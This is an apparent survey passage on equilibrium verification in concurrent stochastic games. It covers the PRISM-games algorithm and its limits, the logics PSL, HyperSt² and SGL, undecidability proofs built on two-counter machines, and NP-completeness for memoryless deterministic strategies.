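If both goals have a time limit, the algorithm uses backward induction, which stops after that many steps and gives an exact result. If neither has one, it uses value iteration, which repeats the steps until the values barely change. If only one goal has a limit, the tool adds a step counter to the states and treats both goals as unlimited.

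The matrix game may have several equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with a stag hunt between one hunter and a coalition of two others. If nobody cooperates, the single hunter gets 2 and the coalition gets 4. If everybody cooperates, they get 6 and 9. Both outcomes are equilibria, and a third equilibrium, in randomised strategies, also gives 2 and 4. The algorithm keeps the cooperative equilibrium, which has the highest total payoff, 15.

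PRISM-games finds the equilibria using the fact that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action either is a best response or has probability 0. It passes these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a logical combination of inequalities. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, PRISM-games excludes it and runs the solver again, until none are left.

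Finding the equilibria takes the most computation. If two players have 16 actions each, there are more than 4.2 billion ways to choose which actions they use with positive probability. In tests on generated games, the faster of two solvers took 0.04 seconds on a game with two actions per player and 6,368 seconds on a game with 12 actions per player, which had 523,251 equilibria. The slower solver did not finish the larger game within two hours.

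### What the result guarantees

On the running example, the algorithm gives a different answer from the semantics with ε = 0.1. At s1, agent 2 chooses between the payoff pairs (0.8, 0.8) for help and (0, 0.9) for grab, and the only exact equilibrium of this one-player choice is grab. At s0, agent 1 therefore chooses between (0.5, 0) for risk and (0, 0.9) for pass, and picks risk. The algorithm returns 0.5 for every ε because it never computes approximate equilibria within a state.

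Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that the computed profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium after enough iterations, and (risk, grab) is one. Their claim that the computed profile also has the highest total relies on the algorithm picking the best equilibrium in each matrix game. That argument does not cover approximate equilibria such as (pass, help). A designer who thinks a gain of 0.1 is too small to tempt agent 2 should include a penalty for switching in the payoffs.

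Even among exact equilibria, picking the best total in each state may not give the best total from the start. Suppose agent 1 can take a risk or pass, and the risk gives agents 1 and 2 payoffs of 0.5 and 0.9. If agent 1 passes, agent 2 can no longer succeed, but chooses whether agent 1 succeeds with probability 0.6 or 0.4. The algorithm assumes that agent 2 chooses 0.6, so agent 1 passes and the total is 0.6. If agent 2 instead planned to choose 0.4, agent 1 would take the risk and the total would be 1.4. That profile is also subgame-perfect, since agent 2 gets nothing from either choice after a pass. The algorithm's equilibrium therefore has the best total only in the sense that it is best at each step, given the choices already made for later states.

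The game must also meet certain conditions when goals have no time limit. The 2018 paper requires that it contain no part in which the players could stay forever but could also leave. The 2020 version requires that, whatever the players do, play reaches with probability 1 a state that settles each player's goal. As worded, this condition would require a player with the goal F t1 to reach t1 with probability 1, so the running example, which has dead ends, fails it. The remedy is to add the label fail1 to the states from which agent 1 can no longer succeed, and to write the goal as ¬fail1 U t1. For expected rewards until a target, play must reach the target with probability 1 under every profile.

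Otherwise, the computed values may never converge, as an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues shows. Agent 1 moves at one state and agent 2 at another, and each can stop the game or hand the move to the other. If agent 1 stops, agent 1 gets 1/4 and agent 2 gets 3/4. If agent 2 stops, these payoffs are reversed. Each agent would rather have the other stop, so the computed values alternate between (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4) from one iteration to the next.

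PRISM-games tests whether the total payoff has converged, because several equilibria with different individual payoffs can share the same best total. In this example the total is always 1, so that test would not detect the problem. The tool therefore has to check the conditions on the game separately, which it can do with standard graph algorithms.

When the conditions hold, the values converge, but the tool cannot determine how close they are to their limit when it stops. A small change between two iterations does not imply a small error, even in Markov decision processes. For these and for turn-based games between opponents, other methods compute lower and upper bounds and stop when the two are close. The 2020 paper suggests extending such methods to concurrent games. In practice, all the profiles the tool produced for the 2018 case studies were exact equilibria.

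### Case studies

The 2018 paper tests the operator on four concurrent games. In *Aloha*, three users send packets over a shared channel and wait for a random time after each failure. In *robot coordination*, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and try to swap places without crashing. In *medium access*, two users with limited energy share a channel, and in *power control*, two phones set their transmission strength. The table lists the largest version of each game and the time taken to check the formula on a 2.1 GHz processor.

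| Case study | States | Transitions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 2,308,349 | 10,362,711 | 212 |
| Robot coordination | 389,377 | 27,267,419 | 5,386 |
| Medium access | 25,921 | 178,879 | 6,937 |
| Power control | 32,812 | 260,924 | 69 |

The number of states is a poor guide to the running time. Medium access has about a ninetieth as many states as Aloha but took 33 times as long. Solving matrix games takes up most of the running time, and in many of Aloha's states the players have no real choice. Kwiatkowska and colleagues put the limit at tens of thousands of states within two hours for models where the players have choices in almost every state.

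To measure the benefit of equilibria, they first computed a zero-sum (maximin-optimal) strategy for one coalition, then fixed it and computed the best and worst results the other coalition could obtain against it. Compared with these results, at least one side gained from the equilibrium in every case study. Neither side lost in all but one case, where the gains were much larger than the losses. The paper plots the gains for various deadlines and parameters and gives no single figure for their size.

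The strategies show where the gains come from. On a grid of at least four by four cells with no deadline, the robots avoid each other and both arrive with probability 1. If the deadline leaves time only for the diagonal route, both take it and risk a crash. In medium access, the users take turns if they have enough time and otherwise transmit simultaneously.

All four games reward coordination, which favours equilibria. In the running example, the exact equilibrium and the zero-sum strategy are both to play risk, so nobody gains by switching to the equilibrium. In the version where the partner holds shares, switching from the zero-sum strategy to the equilibrium (pass, help) raises the payoffs from 0.5 and 0.125 to 0.8 and 1. The gain depends on whether the other side has a reason to cooperate.

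### More coalitions, public signals and fairness

The operator allows only two coalitions and treats each as a single player, so it cannot express that three agents with separate goals are in equilibrium. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extends the operator to any number of coalitions and applies it to a secret-sharing protocol and a game about contributions to a public good.

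Merging a coalition into one player also lets its members toss coins together. Suppose that two teammates and an opponent each show one side of a coin at the same time, and the team wins if the teammates match each other but not the opponent. The team can guarantee a win with probability 1/2 if the teammates share a coin toss, but only 1/4 if they must toss separately. The merged player has the shared toss, so the computed value can be too high for devices that cannot coordinate their randomness. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies such distributed randomisation, with an implementation that builds on PRISM-games.

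In a correlated equilibrium, even agents with different goals can coordinate through a random public signal that recommends an action to each of them. No agent gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes receives 1 and the other receives 0.5. If both go, they crash and receive 0, and if both wait, each receives 0.5. Each of the two deterministic Nash equilibria favours one robot, and in the randomised one each robot expects only 0.5. If a fair coin decides who goes first, each expects 0.75, and neither gains by disobeying.

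Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) added correlated equilibria to PRISM-games in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, and found them easier to compute than Nash equilibria, more equitable, and in some cases better for the agents jointly. They are easier to compute because their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires these probabilities to be products of the agents' individual action probabilities. The signals that coordinate agents in a correlated equilibrium help less in a turn-based game, because only one agent moves at a time and its action must be a best response anyway. At s1 in the running example, agent 2 would ignore a recommendation to help.

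The same paper introduces social fairness as another way of choosing among equilibria. As *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) explains, social fairness minimises the difference between the players' payoffs, which their total does not reflect. Fairness alone can select a poor equilibrium, since it ranks payoffs of 0.2 and 0.2 above payoffs of 0.8 and 0.9.

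In mid-2026 the current release of PRISM-games was still version 3.2.1, from January 2024. Its parent tool PRISM, for models without competing players, reached version 4.11 in October 2026. New work on games has appeared mainly as separate extensions. *Artifact for "Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games"* (He and Parker, 2026) provides one for games whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. Such uncertainty matters for equilibria because small errors in a model can change them. In the running example, agent 2 would help if the true probabilities were 0.86 for help and 0.85 for grab, instead of 0.8 and 0.9.

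### Translating the operator into HyperSt²

Gerlach and colleagues prove that HyperSt² can express the equilibrium operator on turn-based games if the goals have no time limits and contain no strategy quantifiers. Rewards are also excluded. The translation uses six plays. For the running example it is

∀v0 ∀w0 ∀v1 ∀w1 ∃v2 ∃w2 ( init_v0 ∧ init_w0 ∧ v1 = w1 → v2 = w2 ∧ Φ ),

where Φ is

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩_v0,v1,w1 ( T(v0) ≥ x ∧ E(v1, w1) ∧ ‖1,2‖_w0,v2,w2 ( E(v2, w2) → T(v0) ≥ T(w0) ) ).

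T(v) is the total P(◇t1_v) + P(◇t2_v), and E(v, w) is the condition for an ε-equilibrium, where w is the play in which one agent deviates. The first strategy quantifier selects the candidate profile. Play v0 gives its total from the initial state, and v1 and w1 are used to check that it is an equilibrium from an arbitrary state. The second quantifier ranges over all rival profiles. If a rival is also an equilibrium, which is checked with v2 and w2, its total in w0 must not exceed the candidate's. The length of the translation is proportional to that of the original formula.

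Subgame perfection is defined by choosing a profile first and then testing it from every state, whereas in the translation the states have to be chosen first. Gerlach and colleagues argue that this reversal makes no difference if the formula has no nested strategy quantifiers. That is true for strategies with unlimited memory but not for memoryless ones, as a variant of the counterexample to the algorithm shows. In this variant, risk still gives payoffs of 0.5 and 0.9, but if agent 1 passes, agent 2 can choose between the payoffs (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0).

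Agent 2 should choose the first pair, so agent 1 should pass, which gives a total of 0.7. Even with ε = 0.01, no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium has a total above 0.8. Yet the translated formula is true for x = 1.4 over memoryless strategies. If v1 is s0, the candidate can be the profile in which agent 1 takes the risk because agent 2 threatens to choose (0.4, 0). If v1 is s1, the candidate can instead be the profile in which agent 1 takes the risk and agent 2 would choose (0.6, 0.1). Both profiles have a total of 1.4, and each passes the only test applied to it.

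With unlimited memory, one profile can combine the two, as in the signing game. That profile meets the definition the theorem uses but still relies on a threat that is not credible. The translation is therefore least reliable for memoryless strategies, where checking HyperSt² is easiest.

Nested equilibria cause a separate problem. An rPATL formula can state, for example, that two robots can reach, with probability at least 0.75, a state from which they have an equilibrium with a total expected time of at most 5. Replacing the expected times with probabilities would still leave an equilibrium condition inside a probability term. To translate that condition, a HyperSt² formula would have to consider new plays from the state just reached and also test the profile from every other state. But HyperSt² allows state quantifiers only at the beginning of a formula, where the state that the outer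 play will reach is not yet known.

Gerlach and colleagues can translate formulas that combine equilibrium conditions with "and", "or" and "not" by using new plays for each condition. Whether HyperSt² can express formulas with nested equilibrium conditions in some other way is an open problem.

Nested formulas are not a problem when checking a given game. PRISM-games first computes the states where the inner formula is true, then marks them with an ordinary label that replaces the inner formula. One could do the same before passing a formula to a HyperSt² checker, but the labels would have to be recomputed for each game, whereas a translation has to work for all games.

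### A dedicated operator or a general logic

The dedicated operator's main advantage is that its algorithm solves one small matrix game at a time. This lets PRISM-games handle models with millions of states, and the tool also returns the strategies. The operator is probably the best place to start for a designer who wants good strategies for a few cooperating devices and whose model meets the conditions.

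But the operator can only describe the total that the selected equilibrium achieves. It cannot express that every equilibrium is safe, that agent 2 receives at least 0.3 in some equilibrium, or that an existing controller is a best response. PSL can express all of these by changing the quantifiers in its equilibrium formula or adding a condition to it. For rPATL, the tool had to be extended separately to support more coalitions, correlated equilibria and fairness.

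A general logic also makes a claim's meaning easier to inspect. PSL's formula for the equilibrium with the highest total shows which profiles are compared and where ε appears. In rPATL these details are part of the operator's definition, and in the running example the definition and the algorithm can give totals as far apart as 1.6 and 0.5. A designer who uses the operator can separately verify the strategies PRISM-games returns as a given profile. This confirms that the profile is an equilibrium, but not that its total is the highest.

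## Why checking is undecidable when memory is unlimited

PSL and HyperSt² can express more than the equilibrium operator of PRISM-games, but no algorithm can check all their formulas if strategies may use unlimited memory. An agent with enough memory can carry out a computation while it plays, and a formula or an equilibrium condition can force it to compute correctly. A model checker would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

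### The theorems

As Baier and colleagues report, Brázdil, Brožek, Forejt and Kučera proved in 2006 that no algorithm can decide whether the single agent in a Markov decision process has a strategy that makes a given formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) true. PCTL consists of threshold formulas with one temporal operator each, such as P≥0.5(◇p), which may be nested. The result holds whether strategies are deterministic or randomised and whether their memory is finite or unlimited. With unlimited memory, the problem lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy, which means that no formula with quantifiers over natural numbers can define its "yes" instances.

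The other theorem, proved by Ummels and Wojtczak, is that no algorithm can decide whether a turn-based game has a Nash equilibrium in which a given agent, here agent 0, wins with probability 1. This is true even when each agent only wants to reach one of certain end states that play never leaves. The table lists the versions they prove and how many agents are enough to make each one undecidable.

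| Strategies in the equilibrium | Agents | Can a search confirm every "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic, unlimited memory | 9 | no |
| randomised, unlimited memory | 10 | no |
| deterministic, finite memory | 13 | yes |
| randomised, finite memory | 14 | yes |

Only the equilibrium strategies have to be deterministic. Allowing randomised deviations makes no difference, because an agent that can gain by deviating can also gain with a deterministic deviation. The case of randomised equilibria was settled later, and *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) still listed it as open. The theorems do not cover games with only two or three agents.

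### A counter stored as a probability

The proof uses two-counter machines, which have finitely many control states and two counters that hold natural numbers. In each control state, the machine adds 1 to a counter, tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it is not, or halts. These machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide whether a given machine halts.

Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into a game with ten agents. The machine runs forever exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which agent 0 wins with probability 1. Agent 0 keeps track of the counters, agent 1 chooses the instructions, and the other eight agents are monitors, four for each counter.

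Play proceeds in rounds, one for each step of the machine. Each counter has its own gadget, a small part of the game where play ends. In each round, play enters each counter's gadget with probability 1/4 and continues to the next round with probability 1/2.

Inside the gadget, agent 0's strategy determines the probability c of reaching a marked state. Agent 0 stores the counter value i as c = 1/2^i. It can do this without randomising, because the gadget has a loop in which play breaks off with probability 1/2 on each pass, and agent 0 goes round i times before heading for the marked state. The counter value is therefore part of agent 0's plan for the current round, even if play never enters the gadget.

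### One step with numbers

For each counter, two monitors A and B compare the value in every second round with the value in the next round, and another pair covers the rounds in between. If play ends in a gadget of their counter, exactly one of A and B wins. From any round on, play ends in such a gadget with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the winning probabilities of A and B add up to 1/2.

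At the start of each of their rounds, A can quit the game for a payoff of 1/3, and B can quit for 1/6. If either quits, agent 0 gets nothing. In an equilibrium where agent 0 wins with probability 1, nobody quits, so A must expect at least 1/3 and B at least 1/6. Since these numbers already add up to 1/2, A must expect exactly 1/3.

Suppose that agent 0 stores c in this round and c′ in the next, and that the machine increments the counter in between. A wins with probability 1 − c/4 if play enters the gadget in this round, and with probability c′ if it does so in the next. The two rounds together give A

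p = 1/4 · (1 − c/4) + 1/8 · c′ = 1/4 − c/16 + c′/8.

This equals 1/4 exactly when c′ = c/2, which is the correct encoding of an increment.

The game continues past both rounds with probability 1/4, and then the same pair makes its next comparison. If p is always 1/4, A's expected payoff is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Conversely, A's expected payoff must be 1/3 both now and two rounds later, so p = 1/3 − 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/4. Agent 0 therefore cannot offset an error in one round with an opposite error in a later one.

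Suppose the counter is at 2, so c = 1/4, and the machine increments it. The table shows what happens if agent 0 stores 3, 2 or 4 in the next round and there are no errors in the comparisons after that.

| Value stored next | c′ | p | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Who quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | nobody |
| 2 (too low) | 1/4 | 17/64 | 0.349 | 0.151 | B |
| 4 (too high) | 1/16 | 31/128 | 0.326 | 0.174 | A |

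The other instructions work the same way with different weights. For a decrement, c′/32 replaces c′/8, so the balance requires c′ = 2c. Agent 0 cannot decrement a counter that is already at 0, because c′ would have to be 2. For a counter the instruction leaves unchanged, the term is c′/16, which requires c′ = c. The zero-test gadget forces c′ to be 1, and the payoffs balance only if c was also 1.

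Agent 1 decides whether to follow the zero branch or the decrement branch. If it picks the wrong one, agent 0 cannot store a suitable value and a monitor quits. The proof needs a separate agent for this decision because agent 0, which wins with probability 1 on either branch, might randomize between them and split the computation in two. Agent 1 would win with probability at least 1/4 on the zero branch and at most 1/6 on the decrement branch, so in equilibrium it never randomizes between them. Deterministic strategies rule out randomizing, so one agent can play both roles and nine agents suffice.

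If the machine runs forever, following its computation is an equilibrium in which agent 0 wins with probability 1. If it halts, agent 0 cannot continue the computation, and no such equilibrium exists. An algorithm that decides whether such an equilibrium exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof relies on exact equality. Suppose the machine's first two instructions increment the counter and agent 0 then forgets the third increment, as in the second row of the table. B can gain 1/6 − 0.151 = 1/64 by quitting in that round, but play reaches the round only with probability 1/4. Measured from the start of the game, the gain is 1/256, which is small enough to be allowed in an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. Errors in later rounds and at higher counter values give B even smaller gains. The construction therefore does not show that the corresponding question about ε-equilibria is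 undecidable.

### Why the memory has to grow

A memoryless randomised strategy can store any single number c in a gadget, but the number is the same every time. The machine reuses its gadgets in every round, so agent 0 needs a new plan whenever a counter reaches a new value. An automaton with finitely many modes can produce only finitely many values of c, because each combination of a mode and a state has one fixed probability of reaching the marked state.

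Ummels and Wojtczak use this to construct a game in which finite memory is not enough. The machine has one instruction, which repeatedly increments the first counter. They add an eleventh agent that moves first and can end the game at once, which gives it a payoff of 1 and everyone else nothing. If it lets the game continue, it wins whenever agent 0 does. This game has a deterministic equilibrium in which agent 0 wins with probability 1, but no finite-memory equilibrium in which agent 0 wins with positive probability. The strategy would have to produce the infinite sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which finite memory cannot do, so the new agent would rather end the game at the start.

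An algorithm that considers only finite-memory strategies can therefore give a wrong answer for unlimited memory, even when the question is only whether an agent can win at all in some equilibrium.

### One agent and one fixed formula

The same construction works with a single agent if a formula replaces the monitors. Ummels and Wojtczak give the agent every choice in the game, including the monitors' option to quit. A PCTL formula then imposes three conditions. With probability 1, play must reach an end state in which agent 0 would have won, which rules out quitting. The agent must not randomise between instructions, and at the start of every round the relevant monitors must have winning probabilities of exactly 1/3. For one monitor, the last condition has the form

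P( □( round → P(◇a) = 1/3 ) ) = 1,

where "round" marks the start of the rounds in which A compares values and a marks the end states where A would win. The formula is the same for every machine, and only the game changes. This strengthens the result of Brázdil and colleagues, whose proof inspired the construction. A tool that accepted only a short list of approved formulas could still face an undecidable problem.

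For one agent, the undecidability comes from the formula's nesting. The inner condition applies at every round, so it constrains the strategy after infinitely many histories. Without nesting, a formula can only constrain the probabilities of several goals from the start of the game. Ummels and Wojtczak credit Etessami and colleagues with proving this simpler problem decidable for a Markov decision process. The formula compares probabilities only with constants, so the undecidability does not come from the ability to compare two unknown payoffs, which PSL and HyperSt² add to earlier logics.

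With several agents, nesting is unnecessary because a monitor that can quit in any round forces the equality to hold in every round. This works even though the equilibrium condition applies only to payoffs measured from the start of the game.

### What PSL, HyperSt² and SGL inherit

PSL can express both undecidable problems. For one agent, a quantifier ∃x in front of the PCTL formula is enough, since PSL strategies continue inside nested probability terms. For equilibria, the formula is

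∃x0 … ∃x9 ( NE(β) ∧ Pβ(◇w0) = 1 ),

where w0 marks the end states in which agent 0 wins. All the goals are reachability goals, so this is a vanilla formula of nesting depth 1. The restrictions that make PSL cheaper to check for memoryless strategies therefore do not make it decidable for unlimited memory. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* states the general result for agents with perfect recall, meaning agents that can use the whole history.

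Both results apply to HyperSt² too, because its strategies also continue inside nested terms and it can express the same equilibrium condition. Gerlach and colleagues therefore describe its model checking as undecidable in general and decidable when memory is bounded.

SGL needs a slightly different argument. Baier and colleagues derive its undecidability directly from the PCTL result, even for formulas with a single strategy quantifier. But in their formal semantics, a nested threshold formula restarts the strategy. The inner condition P(◇a) = 1/3 would therefore test the strategy from its beginning in every round and could not track a counter whose value changes.

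The SGL formula for an equilibrium with given payoffs avoids this difficulty because it has no nested thresholds. In such an equilibrium of the nine-agent game, agent 0 gets 1 and the construction fixes a rational payoff for each monitor, so all the payoffs are known in advance. With these numbers written into the formula, an algorithm for SGL over deterministic strategies with unlimited memory would decide whether the machine halts.

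The undecidability result is consistent with the existence of PRISM-games, because that tool computes one equilibrium and does not search all equilibria with memory for one that gives a particular agent a payoff of 1.

### Finite memory without a bound

The problem remains undecidable even when the quantifiers are restricted to finite-memory strategies, which have finitely many modes and are the only kind a real device can run. Decidability requires bounding the memory by a specific number.

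To prove this, Ummels and Wojtczak add four more monitors and a third counter that goes up by 1 in every round, and change the game so that agent 0 can still win with probability 1 when the machine halts. If the machine halts after 1,000 steps, the third counter only has to reach about 1,000, so a large enough finite automaton can track it. If the machine never halts, the counter eventually exceeds what any finite automaton can track. The game therefore has a finite-memory equilibrium of the required kind exactly when the machine halts.

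With a fixed bound k on memory, the problem is decidable. An algorithm can guess an automaton with k modes, combine it with the game, and look for a memoryless equilibrium in the combined game. For deterministic strategies this search is finite, and for randomised ones it reduces to a decidable question about real numbers.

One can try k = 1, then k = 2, and so on. This search eventually finds a finite-memory equilibrium if there is one, which explains the "yes" entries in the first table. If there is none, the search runs forever, and the user has no way to know when to stop.

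There is also no algorithm that computes, from the description of a game, a number of modes k that is enough whenever finite memory is enough. If there were, checking up to k modes would decide the problem, which is impossible. For games with 14 agents, the memory needed therefore grows faster than any computable function of the size of the game. A "no" for k = 10 rules out equilibria with at most ten modes, but it is not in general evidence that there are none with eleven.

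Checking also becomes decidable if every play ends after a fixed number of steps. There are then only finitely many histories, so even a strategy that depends on the whole history is a finite list of probabilities.

### What remains decidable with unlimited memory

The easiest case is a finite turn-based game between two agents with exactly opposed ω-regular goals, where an algorithm can decide whether agent 1 can guarantee a payoff of at least a given number. Deterministic finite-memory strategies suffice, and the amount of memory they need depends on the form of the goal. For parity goals, a standard way to write ω-regular goals by numbering the states, Ummels and Wojtczak report that both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. The undecidability results therefore do not affect maximin values in these games.

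For equilibria, the main decidable case is when every agent either wins with probability 1 or loses with probability 1. Ummels and Wojtczak show how to decide whether some equilibrium produces a given list of winners and losers. The method below applies to goals that do not depend on any finite initial part of the play, such as reaching an end state. Adding finite memory to the game brings other ω-regular goals into this form.

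1. For each loser, compute the states from which it could guarantee itself a positive probability of winning, whatever the others did.
2. Remove all these states from the game.
3. Treat all the agents as one, and check whether this single agent can make all the winners win and all the losers lose with probability 1 in what remains.

The removal is necessary because a loser that reached such a state would deviate and secure a positive payoff. What remains is also sufficient, because winners cannot improve on probability 1, and if a loser deviates, the others can switch to strategies that hold its payoff to 0. These punishments may harm the agents that carry them out, so the resulting equilibrium can rely on threats that are not credible.

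The version of the running example where every gamble succeeds has four possible lists.

- Both agents win: there are no losers, so nothing is removed, and (pass, help) achieves the result.
- Only agent 1 wins: the method removes s1, where agent 2 could secure t2. Agent 1 can still take the risk at s0, so an equilibrium exists.
- Only agent 2 wins, or nobody does: the method removes s0, where agent 1 could secure t1. Play starts there, so no equilibrium exists.

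With the original probabilities, the answer is "no" for all four lists, because no profile gives both agents a payoff of 0 or 1. But (risk, grab) is still an equilibrium.

If an equilibrium with a given list of winners and losers exists, then one exists in deterministic finite-memory strategies. This is why the counter construction does not work here. It stores the counters using monitors whose expected payoffs are 1/3 and 1/6, which are impossible when every player's payoff must be 0 or 1. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists takes polynomial time for goals about end states and for parity goals with a bounded number of priorities. For Muller goals, which list the sets of labels that may recur forever, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

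The problem is undecidable when the only requirement is "agent 0 wins with probability 1", because this leaves the other agents' payoffs open. A designer who also requires every other agent to win or lose with probability 1 can run the method on each list of outcomes in which agent 0 wins. With ten agents there are 2⁹ = 512 such lists.

For logics, the corresponding restriction is to compare probabilities only with 0 and 1. Baier and colleagues cite a 2008 result showing that the single-agent problem is decidable for such qualitative goals, even with unlimited memory. In 2012, they left open whether this extends to qualitative SGL, which has several agents and nested strategy quantifiers.

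Restricting PSL to the constants 0 and 1 would not make checking decidable. The undecidable equilibrium formula above uses only the constant 1, but its best-response conditions compare two unknown payoffs. A decidable qualitative fragment of PSL would also have to exclude such comparisons, so it could not express the general definition of a Nash equilibrium.

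## Checking over memoryless deterministic strategies

The undecidability proofs need agents that can store a counter that grows without bound, which memoryless agents cannot do. If memoryless agents are also deterministic, each has only finitely many strategies in a finite game, so a program can decide any SGL or HyperSt² formula by trying every strategy.

### How many strategies there are

An agent's number of memoryless deterministic strategies is the product of the numbers of actions in the states it owns, which is at most |Act|^|S|. In the running example, each agent has two strategies, which gives the four profiles seen earlier. With one shared dead end, the game has six states, and two action names are enough, so the general bound is much looser, at 2⁶ = 64 strategies per agent.

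A game with 20 states and 3 actions in each has 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 profiles, regardless of which agent controls which state. A program that tested a million profiles per second would need about an hour to test them all. With 40 states, it would need about 385,000 years.

### Checking one profile

Testing a single profile is easy even in large games. The main step is to compute each agent's best payoff in the Markov decision process that the other agents' strategies leave it. For a reachability goal of agent i, a linear program does this. It has a variable x_s for each state s and looks for the smallest non-negative values that satisfy three conditions:

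- x_s = 1 if s is a target state;
- x_s ≥ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x_s′ for every action a, if agent i owns s;
- x_s = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x_s′ for the action a that the profile prescribes, if another agent owns s.

The solution x_s is the highest probability with which agent i can reach a target from s. For agent 2 under (pass, help), the conditions at s1 are x_s1 ≥ 0.8 and x_s1 ≥ 0.9, and pass adds x_s0 = x_s1. The smallest solution is 0.9, which exceeds agent 2's payoff of 0.8, so the profile is not an equilibrium. The program must find the smallest values because at states such as the dead end, the condition only compares x_s with itself, so any number would satisfy it.

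Baier and colleagues use the same method for goals that a Rabin automaton describes. They combine the game with the automaton and introduce one variable for each pair of a game state and an automaton state. The system still has polynomial size, and linear programs are solvable in polynomial time.

The linear program avoids the need to check each deviation separately. If two agents own ten states each in the game with 20 states, each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies. Checking one profile by trying every strategy would require analysing 118,098 Markov chains, whereas two linear programs give the same answer.

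### Finding an equilibrium

Because one profile is easy to check, the constrained existence problem is in NP for memoryless deterministic equilibria. Ummels and Wojtczak prove this for turn-based games with reachability, parity, Streett, Rabin or Muller goals. The certificate is the profile, which assigns one action to each state. The checker tests it as above and compares the payoffs with the required bounds.

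The problem is also NP-hard, so it is NP-complete. Other researchers had already proved hardness using concurrent games with any number of agents, but Ummels and Wojtczak need only two agents and goals about end states. They start from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of truth values makes a Boolean formula true. The formula is made of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is made of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or".

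In outline, the game has a state for each literal, where agent 0 decides whether agent 1 wins. Letting agent 1 win marks the literal as true. Each clause also has a state, where agent 1 picks one of the clause's literals and play moves to that literal's state. Play begins at a randomly chosen state. The problem is to decide whether some equilibrium gives agent 0 a payoff of 1 and agent 1 a payoff of exactly 1/2.

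For the formula (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2), play goes to x1 and ¬x1 with probability 1/4 each and to x2 and ¬x2 with probability 1/8 each. It goes to the clauses with probability 1/8, where the first clause, the second clause and an immediate win for agent 1 each have probability 1/3. Agent 1 loses with the remaining probability of 1/8.

| Literals that agent 0 marks as true | Payoff of agent 1 |
|---|---|
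| x1 and x2 | 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 |
| x1 and ¬x2 | 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 · 2/3 ≈ 0.458 |
| x1, x2 and ¬x2 | 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.625 |

The second row fails because the clause ¬x1 ∨ x2 contains no true literal, and the third fails because agent 0 marks a variable and its negation as true. The probabilities halve from one variable to the next so that such errors can't cancel out. A payoff of exactly 1/2 therefore requires a consistent choice of truth values that makes every clause true.

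### When a linear program can replace a quantifier

The problem is in NP even though the formula for an equilibrium has the form "there is a profile such that for all deviations ...". A universal quantifier after an existential one normally makes a certificate hard to check, but here the linear program checks all deviations, because each test involves one agent optimising while everybody else's strategy stays fixed.

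The table shows how much this shortcut helps with reachability goals. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and Σ₂ is the level of the polynomial hierarchy for problems of the form "there is an x such that for every y ...".

| Claim | Bound from the quantifiers | Best bound here |
|---|---|---|
| A given profile is an equilibrium | coNP | P |
| An equilibrium with given payoff bounds exists | Σ₂ | NP |
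| Agent 1 can guarantee a payoff of at least c | Σ₂ | NP and coNP |
| Agent 1 has a dominant strategy | Σ₂ | Σ₂ |

For the third claim, a strategy of agent 1 certifies a "yes" answer and a strategy of agent 2 certifies a "no" answer. Dominance doesn't fit the linear program directly. Refuting it requires an alternative strategy for agent 1 and a strategy for agent 2, but agent 2 must use the same strategy against both the alternative and the original, so no single Markov decision process describes this choice.

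### Types of SGL formulas

A designer can also nest strategy quantifiers more deeply than these claims do. Baier and colleagues show that each additional alternation raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. The class Σₖ allows k alternating quantifiers starting with "there is", and Πₖ allows k starting with "for every". The class Δₖ₊₁ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can get the answer to any question in Σₖ in one step. Σ₁ is NP, Π₁ is coNP and Δ₁ is P.

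Every SGL formula has a *type*, which is one of these classes and follows from the formula's structure:

- A formula without strategy quantifiers has type Δ₁.
- Negation exchanges Σₖ and Πₖ and leaves Δₖ unchanged.
- A threshold formula has type Δₖ₊₁ if the highest type inside it is Σₖ or Πₖ. If the highest type inside it is Δₖ, it also has type Δₖ.
- ⟨⟨B⟩⟩Φ has type Σₖ if Φ has type Δₖ, and type Σₖ₊₁ if Φ has type Σₖ or Πₖ.

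The paper starts the count at Δ₀, which would put a formula with one quantifier in P. Starting at Δ₁, which is also P, agrees with the paper's hardness results.

These rules follow the steps of a guess-and-check algorithm. For ⟨⟨B⟩⟩Φ, the algorithm guesses one action for each state that B owns, then checks Φ under this strategy. For a threshold formula, it first finds the states where the inner formulas are true. It then treats the agents without a fixed strategy as a single adversary and uses a linear program to compute the lowest or highest probability that the adversary can cause.

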